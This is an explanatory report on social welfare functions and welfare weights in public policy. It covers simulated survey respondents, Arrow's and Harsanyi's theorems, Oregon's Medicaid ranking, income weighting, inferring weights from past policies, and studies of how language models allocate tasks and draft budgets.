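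A model's overall totals can be close to the real ones even when it predicts individuals' answers poorly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on an American survey and a 63-country survey. When the models gave a probability for each possible answer, most of their totals came fairly close to the real ones. But no model predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of what people with the same demographics usually say, and on the international survey the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. The models also greatly overstated how much identity affects people's answers. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

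A government that used a simulated sample to find the group most in need could easily choose the wrong one. Chen and colleagues compared which group held each attitude most strongly in the real and simulated data. The models picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and in most of the international ones. In this study, the most capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest, though newer models may do better.

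Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found the opposite error. They gave models each real respondent's demographic profile and eight of their earlier answers. The simulated groups were more alike than the real ones, and some differences in attitudes were reversed, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. The earlier answers might explain the contrast with Chen and colleagues, who supplied only demographics. But Pew's twins also had extended profiles, and those twins exaggerated the differences between groups. An analyst therefore cannot correct a silicon sample by shrinking or widening every gap between groups.

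A simulated sample can match a population's overall answers and still fail to represent some of its people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, matched each real respondent with the simulated one whose answers to 100 questions were most similar. They measured how much the answers in each pair differed, focusing on the real people with the poorest matches, and divided the result by the same measure among real people. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as a second real sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. Choosing each answer independently at random, in the proportions found among real people, scored better on both surveys, at 1.16 and 1.25. Stronger models narrowed the gap, but none matched a simple statistical model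 fitted to the real data.

This matters for programme C, which might be most helpful to residents who drink heavily, gamble and are in debt. A silicon sample could contain the right number of drinkers, gamblers and debtors but hardly anyone who is all three. Language models may be useful for trying out a questionnaire, but they are a poor substitute for the missing part of group 1.

### Checks an auditor can run

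An auditor can begin with a coverage table, which lists each step between being affected by a policy and appearing in the figures, and the share of people who get through it. Aiken and colleagues published one for rural Novissi.

| Step | Share who got through |
|---|---|
| Had a voter card | 83–98% of adults |
| Had access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Had used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 72–97% of those who registered |
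| Tried to register | 35–46% |
| Completed registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Were identified as poor by the model | 47% of the poorest 29% |

The steps overlap, so multiplying the shares would exaggerate the loss. The table still shows that a better model would have solved only part of the problem, because more than half of the people the programme was meant for never tried to register. To fill in such a table, an auditor needs a count from outside the system, such as a census or the records of hostels and clinics.

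The next check is to break the results down by group, with enough people in each for a useful estimate. A survey of 1,000 residents would include about 30 of the region's 3,000 bar workers. If their answers typically differed from the average by two points, that average would be uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, which could hide a loss of half a point. Surveyors can solve this by sampling small groups more heavily, then weighting their answers down to match their share of the population. For example, when Pew cut one of its samples to save money, it kept every Asian respondent.

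Simulated respondents need a further test, because a model can reproduce known differences between groups just by reacting to the demographic label in its instructions. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving a model one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic profile. The differences between groups mostly followed the profile, so they came more from the label than from the person's answers. A statistical office can run this test on questions it has already asked. It should consider privacy first, since four demographic facts and eight earlier answers were enough to single out 90% of respondents in one survey.

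Finally, an auditor can calculate how much the missing people could change the result. Suppose the coverage table shows that 6,000 residents are missing, and that nobody knows how the programmes would affect them. If each effect lies somewhere between −0.2 and +1.0, the range in the original table, the true totals lie within these bounds:

| Programme | Measured total | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
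|---|---|---|---|
| A: transport | 25,200 | 24,000 | 31,200 |
| B: mental health service | 14,000 | 12,800 | 20,000 |
| C: alcohol and gambling limits | 22,400 | 21,200 | 28,400 |

B cannot come first on this measure, because its highest possible total is below A's lowest. The data can't show whether A or C is better. C comes out ahead if the missing residents gain at least 0.47 points more from it than from A (2,800 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.47). The region could try to find out whether they do by running a small trial with people it finds through hostels and food banks.

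## Combining gains and losses across people

Even with complete and accurate figures, the region can't choose a programme until it decides how far a gain to one resident makes up for a loss, or a smaller gain, to another. Choosing a social welfare function means making that decision. Economists and philosophers have proposed several functions, which rank the three programmes differently.

### Four formulas

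In the formulas below, u₁ is the first resident's life satisfaction under a programme, u₂ is the second's, and so on up to the last resident, uₙ. The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's score:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The weighted sum first multiplies each score by that person's welfare weight:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a function, originally for incomes, in which a gain counts for more the worse off the person is:

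W = (u₁^(1−ε) + u₂^(1−ε) + … + uₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ (1−ε)

The number ε (epsilon) measures how much the user dislikes inequality. When ε is 0, the formula simply adds up the scores. When ε is 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, so analysts add up the logarithms of the scores instead. With ε at 1, a small gain to someone with a score of 4 counts twice as much as the same gain to someone with a score of 8. With ε at 2, it counts four times as much.

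Maximin ranks policies by the score of the worst-off person alone:

W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Maximin is best known from the work of the philosopher John Rawls, though he applied it to goods such as income and opportunity, and to a society's basic institutions rather than to individual programmes.

The table applies these rules to the region. It shows the average score instead of the sum; both give the same ranking. For Atkinson's function, it shows the score that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The last row shows how residents would vote if each chose the programme that most improved their own life satisfaction.

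| Rule | A: transport | B: mental health service | C: alcohol and gambling limits | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum (average) | 6.85 | 6.80 | 6.86 | C |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 6.65 | 6.72 | 6.74 | C |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 6.41 | 6.64 | 6.61 | B |
| Maximin | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 | B |
| Majority vote | 80,000 votes | 20,000 votes | 0 votes | A |

Under Atkinson's function, B overtakes C when ε reaches about 1.5. But the function depends on ratios between scores, so this threshold depends on where the scale starts. If the region measured scores as distances above 1, the Treasury's score for a life no better than being dead, B would overtake C when ε reached about 1.2.

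Maximin would still put B first if the service raised group 1's satisfaction by only 0.61 points and the other programmes greatly improved everyone else's lives. It is also awkward to use with individual answers, because among 100,000 people a few will answer 0, and the ranking would then depend on them alone, even if one of them had misread the question.

The vote has the opposite weakness. Most of A's support comes from group 2, whose members each gain 0.02 points more from A than from C. Members of group 1, who each lose a full point if the region chooses A over B, are outvoted four to one.

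### How much weight would change the result

The region could keep a weight of 1 for groups 2 and 3 and vary the weight *w* on group 1. The arithmetic is the same as for an uneven satisfaction scale, because making group 1's points larger changes the totals in the same way as giving them more weight. C's total, 12,000*w* + 14,000, equals A's 25,200 when *w* is about 0.93, and equals B's 20,000*w* when *w* is 1.75. A therefore comes first when *w* is below about 0.93, C when it is between the two values, and B when it is above 1.75.

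A survey that misses 7% of group 1 also changes the group's weight, in effect setting it to 0.93. An official who wants to fund B could therefore argue from psychology, ethics or gaps in the data. An auditor should ask which argument the official is making, because evidence can settle only some of them.

### Arrow's theorem

A vote spares the region from comparing the size of people's gains. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has a serious flaw once there are at least three options. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out his conditions:

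- The method works for any rankings that people might hold.
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

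Arrow showed that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preference for A over B always prevails whatever everyone else wants, meets all four conditions.

Majority voting can fail the second condition. Suppose three councillors rank the programmes as follows:

| Councillor | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | A | B | C |
| Evan | B | C | A |
| Farah | C | A | B |

Dina and Farah prefer A to B, Dina and Evan prefer B to C, and Evan and Farah prefer C to A. Whatever the council adopts, two of the three would prefer another option. The region's vote has no such cycle, because A beats each of the others by 80,000 to 20,000.

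Other voting methods always produce a result, but the results can differ. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three methods choose three different winners from the same 23 ballots. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. An instant run-off eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked-pairs method discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, A over B, and puts B first.

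Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual response is to relax the independence condition and let opinions of C affect the ranking of A and B. The unanimity condition looks harder to give up, although Amartya Sen showed that it can conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves.

### Comparing welfare between people

Arrow's theorem covers methods that take only people's rankings as input. Sen showed in 1970 that the theorem still holds when a method also measures how strongly each person feels, if those measurements can't be compared across people. When welfare can be compared across people, other rules become available, and which ones depends on the kind of comparison.

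| Comparison the figures support | Example | Rule it allows |
|---|---|---|
| None between people | She prefers B to A | Voting methods, within Arrow's limits |
| Levels | Someone at 4 is worse off than someone at 7 | Maximin |
| Changes | Going from 4 to 5 is as big a gain as going from 7 to 8 | Utilitarian sum |
| Ratios | Someone at 8 has twice the welfare of someone at 4 | Atkinson's function |

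Adding up WELLBYs requires changes in satisfaction to be comparable across people. The evidence that they are is reasonable but not precise enough to separate C from A. Maximin requires weaker assumptions about measurement, because group 1 stays at the bottom however the scale is stretched, as long as everyone uses it in the same way. A region that distrusted its satisfaction scale could therefore defend B more easily on measurement grounds, but it would have to accept a much stronger view about who matters.

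### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. He made three assumptions:

1. Each person chooses consistently between risky prospects, in the sense of expected utility theory. This means it is possible to give every outcome a number, the person's utility, such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average.
2. A planner who ranks prospects for the whole society is consistent in the same sense.
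3. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner.

Harsanyi proved that the planner must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The third assumption makes the planner's score for a prospect depend only on the individuals' utilities. The first two imply that an even chance of two outcomes has a score halfway between the scores of those outcomes, both for each individual and for the planner. A weighted sum is the only way of combining utilities that always gives the planner a halfway score when every individual's utility is halfway.

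The theorem does not determine the weights, which could even be negative under the third assumption as it stands. Equal weights require a further argument that the planner should be impartial and that the utilities share a common unit.

Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose Programme B has one place left and two residents need it equally. The planner could give it to either of them or toss a coin. All three options have the same expected total, so a planner who adds up utilities is indifferent between them. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both residents a chance. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that being denied a fair chance is a harm, so it belongs in the description of the outcome. This reply saves the theorem but makes it less useful, since statisticians would then have to measure the harm of unfair treatment as well as the benefit of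 the place.

Sen made a different objection in the 1970s. Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles, and the theorem doesn't show that they measure how well someone's life is going. Suppose a resident is indifferent between a certain life satisfaction of 6.25 and an even chance of 4 or 9. If her other choices follow the same pattern, her utility is the square root of her life satisfaction. Adding up these square roots is the same as using Atkinson's function with an ε of 0.5, which gives more weight to gains for people with low scores. The survey has no questions about gambles, so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding up WELLBYs. Sen also thought it wrong for a welfare function to ignore how unequally welfare is spread.

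### Adding up what an AI has learned

Software can infer what a person wants by looking for a reward function that would make her observed behaviour optimal. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) explain why adding these functions across people is an unsound way to choose a policy for a group. Doubling all the numbers in one person's reward function leaves her best course of action unchanged, so her behaviour can't reveal which version is correct. But doubling them can change which policy has the highest total.

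For the region, a system might infer that group 1 values A at 0, C at 0.6 and B at 1. Values of 0, 1.2 and 2 would explain the same behaviour, and so would 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The scale therefore acts as a weight on group 1's welfare, although nobody chose that weight. If the other groups' values stay fixed, C wins with the original values, B wins with the doubled ones and A wins with the halved ones.

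Alamdari and colleagues use voting methods instead, because those need only rankings. But a policy here is a full set of instructions for what to do in every situation, and there are far too many policies to list on a ballot. They describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible policies then form a solid shape, and measuring its volume replaces counting policies. A policy's rank for a given person is the fraction of the volume that contains policies she likes less. Doubling her reward function doesn't change that fraction.

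This lets them adapt several rules:

- Borda count: add up the fractions and choose the policy with the highest total.
- Approval: choose the policy that the most people prefer to, say, 90% of all policies.
- Proportional veto: reject a policy if a large enough group agrees on enough alternatives. A group of 60% can block a policy if all its members prefer slightly more than 40% of the possible policies to it.
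- Quantile fairness: make the lowest fraction as high as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 37% of the others.

If the region can divide its budget between the programmes, and half the money produces half the effect, the best split under quantile fairness gives just under a third each to A and B and about 38% to C. Each group prefers this split to about 48% of all possible splits. It produces about 23,900 WELLBYs in total, some 2,100 fewer than spending the whole budget on C. Group size does not affect the split, which would be the same if group 2 had 60 members instead of 60,000.

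Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation of five warehouses where an inspector could visit only one at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers set the scale of each person's losses at random. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well. The sum scored 0.44 and nearly ignored one person. A rule that helped the worst-off person first scored 0.29, and the Borda count and quantile fairness each scored 0.02.

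The test favours the voting methods, because it rescales each person's results to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. If someone's losses had a larger scale because incidents really hurt her more, adding up the losses would rightly have favoured her. The experiment therefore supports voting only where the scales are arbitrary. Alamdari and colleagues also say that the methods need better algorithms to scale beyond thousands of people, situations and actions, and that people might gain by misrepresenting their preferences.

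### What comparisons between options can reveal

Companies train language models partly on people's choices between pairs of answers. A government could likewise train a model on residents' choices between pairs of policies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this kind of training. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the standard method ranks options exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore favours options that many people find acceptable over options that a narrower majority strongly supports, even if engineers think they are only estimating quality.

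Like the Borda count, it is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose someone adds a slightly worse copy of A to the example with 23 voters, and every voter ranks the copy just below A. A gains 23 points for beating the copy, C gains 15 and B gains 11. The totals become 43 for A, 40 for C and 35 for B, so A goes from last place to first. This is a practical risk when software generates policy options, because it can easily produce a dozen versions of one idea. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options that resemble many others, but someone still has to define how similar two policies are.

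In practice, models score options using a limited set of features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one option above another even when everyone prefers the second. This can happen because fitting the many other comparisons well can require a formula that gets the unanimous one wrong.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. If half the residents choose A and half choose B, they might all be nearly indifferent or split into two camps with strong, opposite views. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people make up the population, and therefore to apply any social welfare function. A government designing a consultation may therefore learn more by asking each person a second question than by surveying more people.

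Halpern and colleagues discuss choosing by lottery when majorities form a cycle. A maximal lottery sets the odds so that, on average, no other option or lottery would beat it by majority preference. For the 23 voters, it gives B a chance of 7 in 11, A 3 in 11 and C 1 in 11. Its worst-case loss of welfare is about as small as possible among methods that use only one anonymous comparison per person. Few councils would choose a law by lottery, but a region could divide a budget in proportion to the odds.

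### Oregon's list

Oregon tried to rank medical treatments by formula when it set out to cover more poor residents under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The plan would have added about 77,000 uninsured people while cutting benefits for poor women and children already covered (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The state published its first list, of about 2,000 procedures, in May 1990. Perry and Hotze (2011) write in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* that the list might have led the state to pay for tooth caps but not for emergency appendicitis surgery.

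The standard method is to divide the cost of each service by its expected health benefit and fund the services with the lowest results first. In *Oregon priority setting process*, Hadorn quotes the argument that this produces the most health for a given budget. In an invented example, a $50 dental treatment adds 0.05 of a healthy year, and a $20,000 operation saves a life and adds ten healthy years. The dental treatment ranks higher because it costs $1,000 per healthy year and the operation costs $2,000. For the price of one operation, the state could treat 400 people's teeth and gain 20 healthy years instead of ten. A utilitarian sum gives no reason to object, because it treats 400 small benefits to different people like one large benefit to a single person.

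Oregon's commissioners did object. They drew up a new list by ranking broad categories of treatment, then ranking the treatments within each category partly by benefit. Treatments that prevented death and led to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. The commissioners also moved some treatments by hand where the result went against common sense. In effect, they gave priority to large benefits, which none of the four formulas does directly.

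The federal government rejected Oregon's revised list on 3 August 1992. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the health department's legal analysis, which found that the list rested substantially on the premise that a disabled person's life was worth less. This conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Part of the problem was a telephone survey in which residents rated the quality of life in different states of health. People without a disability tend to rate life with it lower than disabled people do. The survey also had a large effect on the rankings. Replacing every rating with 0.5 would have moved more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

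The same problem can arise with QALYs even if each QALY counts equally. Saving someone in full health for ten years produces ten QALYs. If the survey rates life with a disability at 0.7, saving a disabled person for ten years produces seven, so saving that person's life counts for less. More accurate ratings would narrow the gap, but some of it would remain for any disability still rated below full health.

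The federal government later approved a version of the plan. Oregon still ranks services. The *Prioritized List Overview* from HERC, the state commission that maintains the list, says the ranking reflects clinical effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and residents' values. The argument over disability continued, and in 2024 a state House committee backed a bill to ban QALYs from the ranking.

### Weighting money by income

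Governments have been more willing to weight money than health. A plain sum of pounds undercounts benefits to poor households, for whom extra money does more. The UK government's 2026 Green Book gives this formula:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

To weight a group's gains and losses, analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up. They then divide the median income by the group's income and raise the result to the power of 1.3, which is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. A saving of £100 counts as about £246 for a group on half the median income and about £41 for a group on twice the median. Analysts who apply the weights must also show the unweighted results.

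The United States briefly had a similar rule. In November 2023, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, to recommend income weights with an exponent of 1.4 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). With these weights, a dollar to someone on half the median income counts about 2.64 times as much as a dollar to someone on the median. Agencies also had to report unweighted figures, but they could present the weighted ones as their main estimate unless these were less informative. The revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024. That year, the Food and Drug Administration took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, according to *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025). The Trump administration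 withdrew the revision in early 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

Some of the difficulties are technical. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) examines the modelling and data problems raised by the American weights. Analysts have to know who finally receives a benefit, which may not be the person it first reaches. For example, a new tram line might save poor tenants money on travel, but the gain could pass to their landlords through higher rents. Research for Britain's Department for Transport covers this kind of shift from one market to another, according to the department's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026).

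The exponent is also uncertain. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting puts the same quantity at 1.0, so the British government currently uses one value to compare people with different incomes and another to compare the present with a richer future. The guidance also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. As the exponent rises from 1.0 to 1.5, the weight for a group on half the median income rises from 2 to 2.83. The Treasury's price for a WELLBY also implies an exponent of 1.0, because it is based on the assumption that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income.

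Income weights convert money into welfare, and by themselves they give no extra priority to the welfare of worse-off people. The region's effects are already in points of life satisfaction, so they don't need the Green Book's weights, and counting group 1's points more would require a separate moral reason. If the effects were in pounds, and groups 2 and 3 had weights of 1, the formula would rank B first once group 1's income fell below about 65% of the national median.

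The Green Book also requires analysts to calculate switching values for their preferred option, which are the values a key assumption would have to reach for the option to stop being the best choice. For programme C, the switching values for the weight on group 1 are 0.93 and 1.75. If the council published both numbers, residents could debate whether a point for someone in group 1 should count more than 1.75 times as much as a point for anyone else. Analysts could also infer a weight from the region's past budgets, but that would show only what earlier councils chose.

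## Finding the priorities hidden in past policies and in AI models

A council that never wrote down a welfare weight may still have acted as if it had one. If the region's council had seen the figures for the three programmes, choosing B would have implied a weight on group 1 above 1.75, and choosing A would have implied one below about 0.93. A single decision gives only a wide range, but a programme that ranks thousands of households provides thousands of comparisons, which together can narrow the range considerably.

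### Working out weights from a ranking

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, applied this idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they kept up school attendance and doctor's visits. Officials decided who was eligible with a proxy means test, which gave each household a poverty score based partly on whether its members spoke an indigenous language.

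A household can rank highly because officials care more about it or because it stands to gain more. As an invented example, suppose an indigenous household would gain 300 pesos from a programme and ranks above another household that would gain 200. If the other household has a weight of 1, the indigenous household's weight must be above 0.67, so officials could give its gains less weight and still rank it higher. If it also ranks below a third household that has a weight of 1 and would gain 240 pesos, its weight must be between 0.67 and 0.8.

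The full model allows for several outcomes:

ΔSᵢ = wᵢ × (b₁Δv₁ᵢ + b₂Δv₂ᵢ + b₃Δv₃ᵢ + a)

Here ΔSᵢ is the value, implied by the policy, of including household *i* in the programme. The three Δv terms are the programme's effects on the household's consumption, its children's sick days and the school days they miss. Each b is the importance of one outcome, and a is the value of making the payment regardless of its effects. The welfare weight wᵢ depends on the household's income, its size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. Households with a higher ΔS should rank higher, apart from random error.

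The researchers first estimated how much each kind of household gained from PROGRESA. Officials had picked 320 of 506 villages at random to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000, so the researchers could compare households in the two groups. On average, PROGRESA raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced children's sick days, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

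The researchers then searched for the weights that would make the actual ranking of 7,767 households most likely. When they ignored the effects, indigenous households appeared to get about 1.8 times the weight of similar households. When they took the effects into account, the estimated weight was 17.4% lower than for other households (16% if the logarithm is converted exactly), because indigenous households' large gains explained their high ranking.

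The evidence that the programme gave indigenous households less weight is weak. The estimate rose above 1 when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale, and also when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. Both estimates still showed less favouritism than the ranking alone suggested. Björkegren and colleagues therefore conclude only that the programme did not give indigenous households a higher weight.

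### What Mexican residents preferred

In 2023, the researchers asked 429 Mexican residents which households should have priority for such payments. They also audited a revised poverty score the government introduced in 2003. The table shows their estimates converted into weights relative to an otherwise identical household.

| Household characteristic | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents in 2023 |
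|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Half the income | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| One more member | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes residents' values as broadly similar to those of the 1999 programme, except that residents favoured indigenous households. The two sets of values mostly agree in direction but differ in size. The 1999 score implied that a household counted for about half as much if its head had finished middle school, while residents would have reduced its weight by only 6%. The revised score came closer to residents' views on every row. Residents answered the survey two decades later, so it can't show what Mexicans wanted in 1999.

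The programme's weights on outcomes also differed from what families seemed to want. Its implicit weight on extra consumption was higher than the households' own, which the researchers interpret as paternalism. Residents also supported some paternalism, and they valued children's health more than the programme's weights implied.

The researchers then ran the model in reverse, using residents' preferences to work out whom the programme would have paid. Indigenous households would have moved far up the ranking, but average consumption would have been only about 1.4% higher, with slightly fewer sick days and missed school days. An official who looked only at these averages would hardly notice the change, though it would matter a great deal to the households that gained or lost a payment.

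### What could make the weights wrong

If researchers leave out a characteristic that officials cared about, its influence will show up in another characteristic. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased policy. Because income and race are correlated, an analyst who leaves race out of the model may conclude that the policy favours people at a certain income level.

Officials may also have been wrong about who would gain. The method uses effects that researchers measured after the programme began, which officials could not have known when they designed the score. The weights therefore describe values that would justify the ranking given those effects, and the officials may have held different values.

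The full method also needs a characteristic that affects how much a household gains but that officials had no reason to favour in itself. Without one, the researchers couldn't separate a preference for certain people from a preference for certain outcomes. They used the detailed make-up of the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials had treated this make-up as a sign of hardship, the researchers could mistake the officials' concern about hardship for an interest in, say, food consumption. The researchers tried different lists of characteristics, but the ranking alone can't show which list is right.

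### Reading weights from taxes

Economists had already used similar reasoning on taxes. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimated what it costs the American government to make people at each income level one dollar better off. Hendren used all income tax returns from 2012 and existing estimates of how people's earnings respond to taxes. A one-dollar tax cut for high earners costs about $0.65, because lower rates lead them to earn more and pay some of the money back in tax. An extra dollar of tax credits for low earners costs about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to receive a larger credit.

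If the government thinks its tax schedule is the best available, it must get equal value from the last dollar it spends on each group. Otherwise it could do better by moving money between them. This gives

w(poor) ÷ 1.15 = w(rich) ÷ 0.65

so a dollar for the poorest must count about 1.77 times as much as a dollar for the richest. Under the formula in Britain's Green Book, a ratio of 1.77 would apply between two households if one had just 55% more income than the other. Stated weights and weights inferred from taxes can therefore be very far apart, though these come from two different countries.

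Hendren treats the ratio as an exchange rate rather than a moral truth, because the government could turn a dollar for the poor into $1.77 for the rich by making taxes less progressive. By his reasoning, a project that gives the poor one dollar is more efficient than one that gives the rich $1.50, even for someone who cares nothing about equality. But the rate depends on how strongly people respond to taxes. If they didn't respond at all, every weight would be 1, so an error in estimating their response would change the weights and look like a difference in values.

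In *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, Lockwood and Weinzierl inferred weights from American taxes between 1979 and 2010. They argue that either these weights have less moral relevance than the method's users hoped, or some of economists' routine assumptions about welfare are wrong.

### Auditing old priorities or adopting them

An auditor can use inferred weights to question those in power, for example when a ministry says it puts the poorest first but its decisions imply a lower weight for them. An audit can also clear a policy of a false charge, as when critics blame ethnic favouritism for a ranking that puts a group first because it gains more. VoxDev suggests that a local charity could audit a proposed vaccine plan and present the results at a public hearing without the government's permission. The charity would still need the proposed allocation and a credible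 estimate of who gains, usually from a trial.

A designer could instead put the inferred weights into a new system's objective, and there are decent reasons to do so. The weights come from decisions that governments made within real budgets, whereas people answering a survey can be generous without spending anything. If elected politicians made those decisions, the weights also have some democratic backing, which an engineer's choice would lack. And a system that starts with the old weights won't change a country's priorities without anyone noticing.

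The system also inherits whatever distorted the earlier decisions, including lobbying, neglect and mistakes. Suppose earlier councils in the region always chose transport because they believed it raised life satisfaction in group 1 by half a point. Given that belief, their choice fits any weight on group 1 up to about 2.5. But transport does nothing for group 1. If the system uses the correct effect and assumes the councils did too, it will infer a weight below 0.93. It will then keep choosing transport, because it has treated the councils' factual error as a value judgment. If designers later update the weights from the system's own decisions, those decisions will seem to confirm the weights.

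Inferred weights are safer to use for auditing a policy than for setting its objective. A ministry can dispute an auditor's mistake, but a wrong weight in an objective affects who receives help until somebody checks it. A council that wants to draw on past decisions could publish the inferred weights beside the ones residents say they want, then vote on which to adopt. Björkegren and colleagues recommend a similar process, in which policymakers audit a proposal, compare its implied values with their own, and redesign it where the two differ.

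### Giving a language model something to share out

A language model may also have priorities that nobody wrote down. Officials who ask one to rank programmes or draft a budget could adopt its priorities without knowing what they are. Researchers have tried to identify these priorities by having models allocate resources and studying their choices.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had each model hand out questions to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The questions tested mathematics or the ability to combine facts from several texts. Receiving a question stood for a work opportunity, so a recipient that got more questions had more "welfare". The researchers measured efficiency by the number of correct answers relative to the cost of producing them. They measured inequality with the Gini index and combined the two:

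score = (1 − Gini) × efficiency

The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Grok 4 from xAI, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They also tried some simple rules for comparison.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the task to whoever has had fewest | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
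| Choose from the most efficient recipients | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

The random allocator scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favour efficiency and accept severe inequality in return. Every model was more efficient than the random allocator and distributed tasks less equally. But a model that mainly prioritised efficiency should have come much closer to 122, and none reached 70. GPT-5-High did worse than DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both efficiency and equality, so its low score can't simply reflect a preference for one over the other.

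Some of the models seem to have judged ability poorly. Each recipient started with a public rating, and the models that rank highest for general conversation tended to keep relying on those ratings after receiving the recipients' results. As with PROGRESA, an observer who sees only the allocation can mistake a wrong belief about who will do well for a preference about who should benefit. The researchers kept only the three latest turns in each model's input, which may have made it harder for the models to learn from results.

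The scoring formula itself involves value judgements. Multiplying the two measures is meant to penalise one-sided strategies, yet the highly unequal rule in the table outscored every model. The formula also ignores need, because equal numbers of tasks count as perfectly fair even if some recipients already have plenty. The models favoured output, which Shi and colleagues call utilitarian, although a utilitarian sum of "welfare" would hardly depend on who received the tasks.

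The models' responses to instructions are more informative. The researchers gave ten of them prompts that promised rewards for equal distribution, threatened punishment for inequality, or appealed to fairness. Promises and threats each raised the equality measure by 0.08 on average, while appeals had less effect. Claude Sonnet 4 changed the most, rising from 0.49 to 0.72 under threat and losing about a quarter of its efficiency. Limiting models to one sentence of reasoning lowered equality, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from 0.59 to 0.45. A government that relied on such a model would be choosing its weights partly through the wording of the prompt, and a small edit could change who gets help.

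### Budgets for Spain and Germany

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 72 items in 12 areas. They ran each model six times per country in April 2026, producing 48 budgets. The prompt gave the size of the budget and described the country's main problems, which for Spain included youth unemployment, a housing crisis and an ageing population.

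On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the budget in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. The researchers put the actual share in Europe at 40% to 45%. Claude came closest, with 25.6% for Spain, while GPT-4o gave only 7.9%. All four models gave housing far more than it actually receives. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost the same budget for both countries, although the prompt described different problems for each. Repeated runs could differ widely. For example, DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24%.

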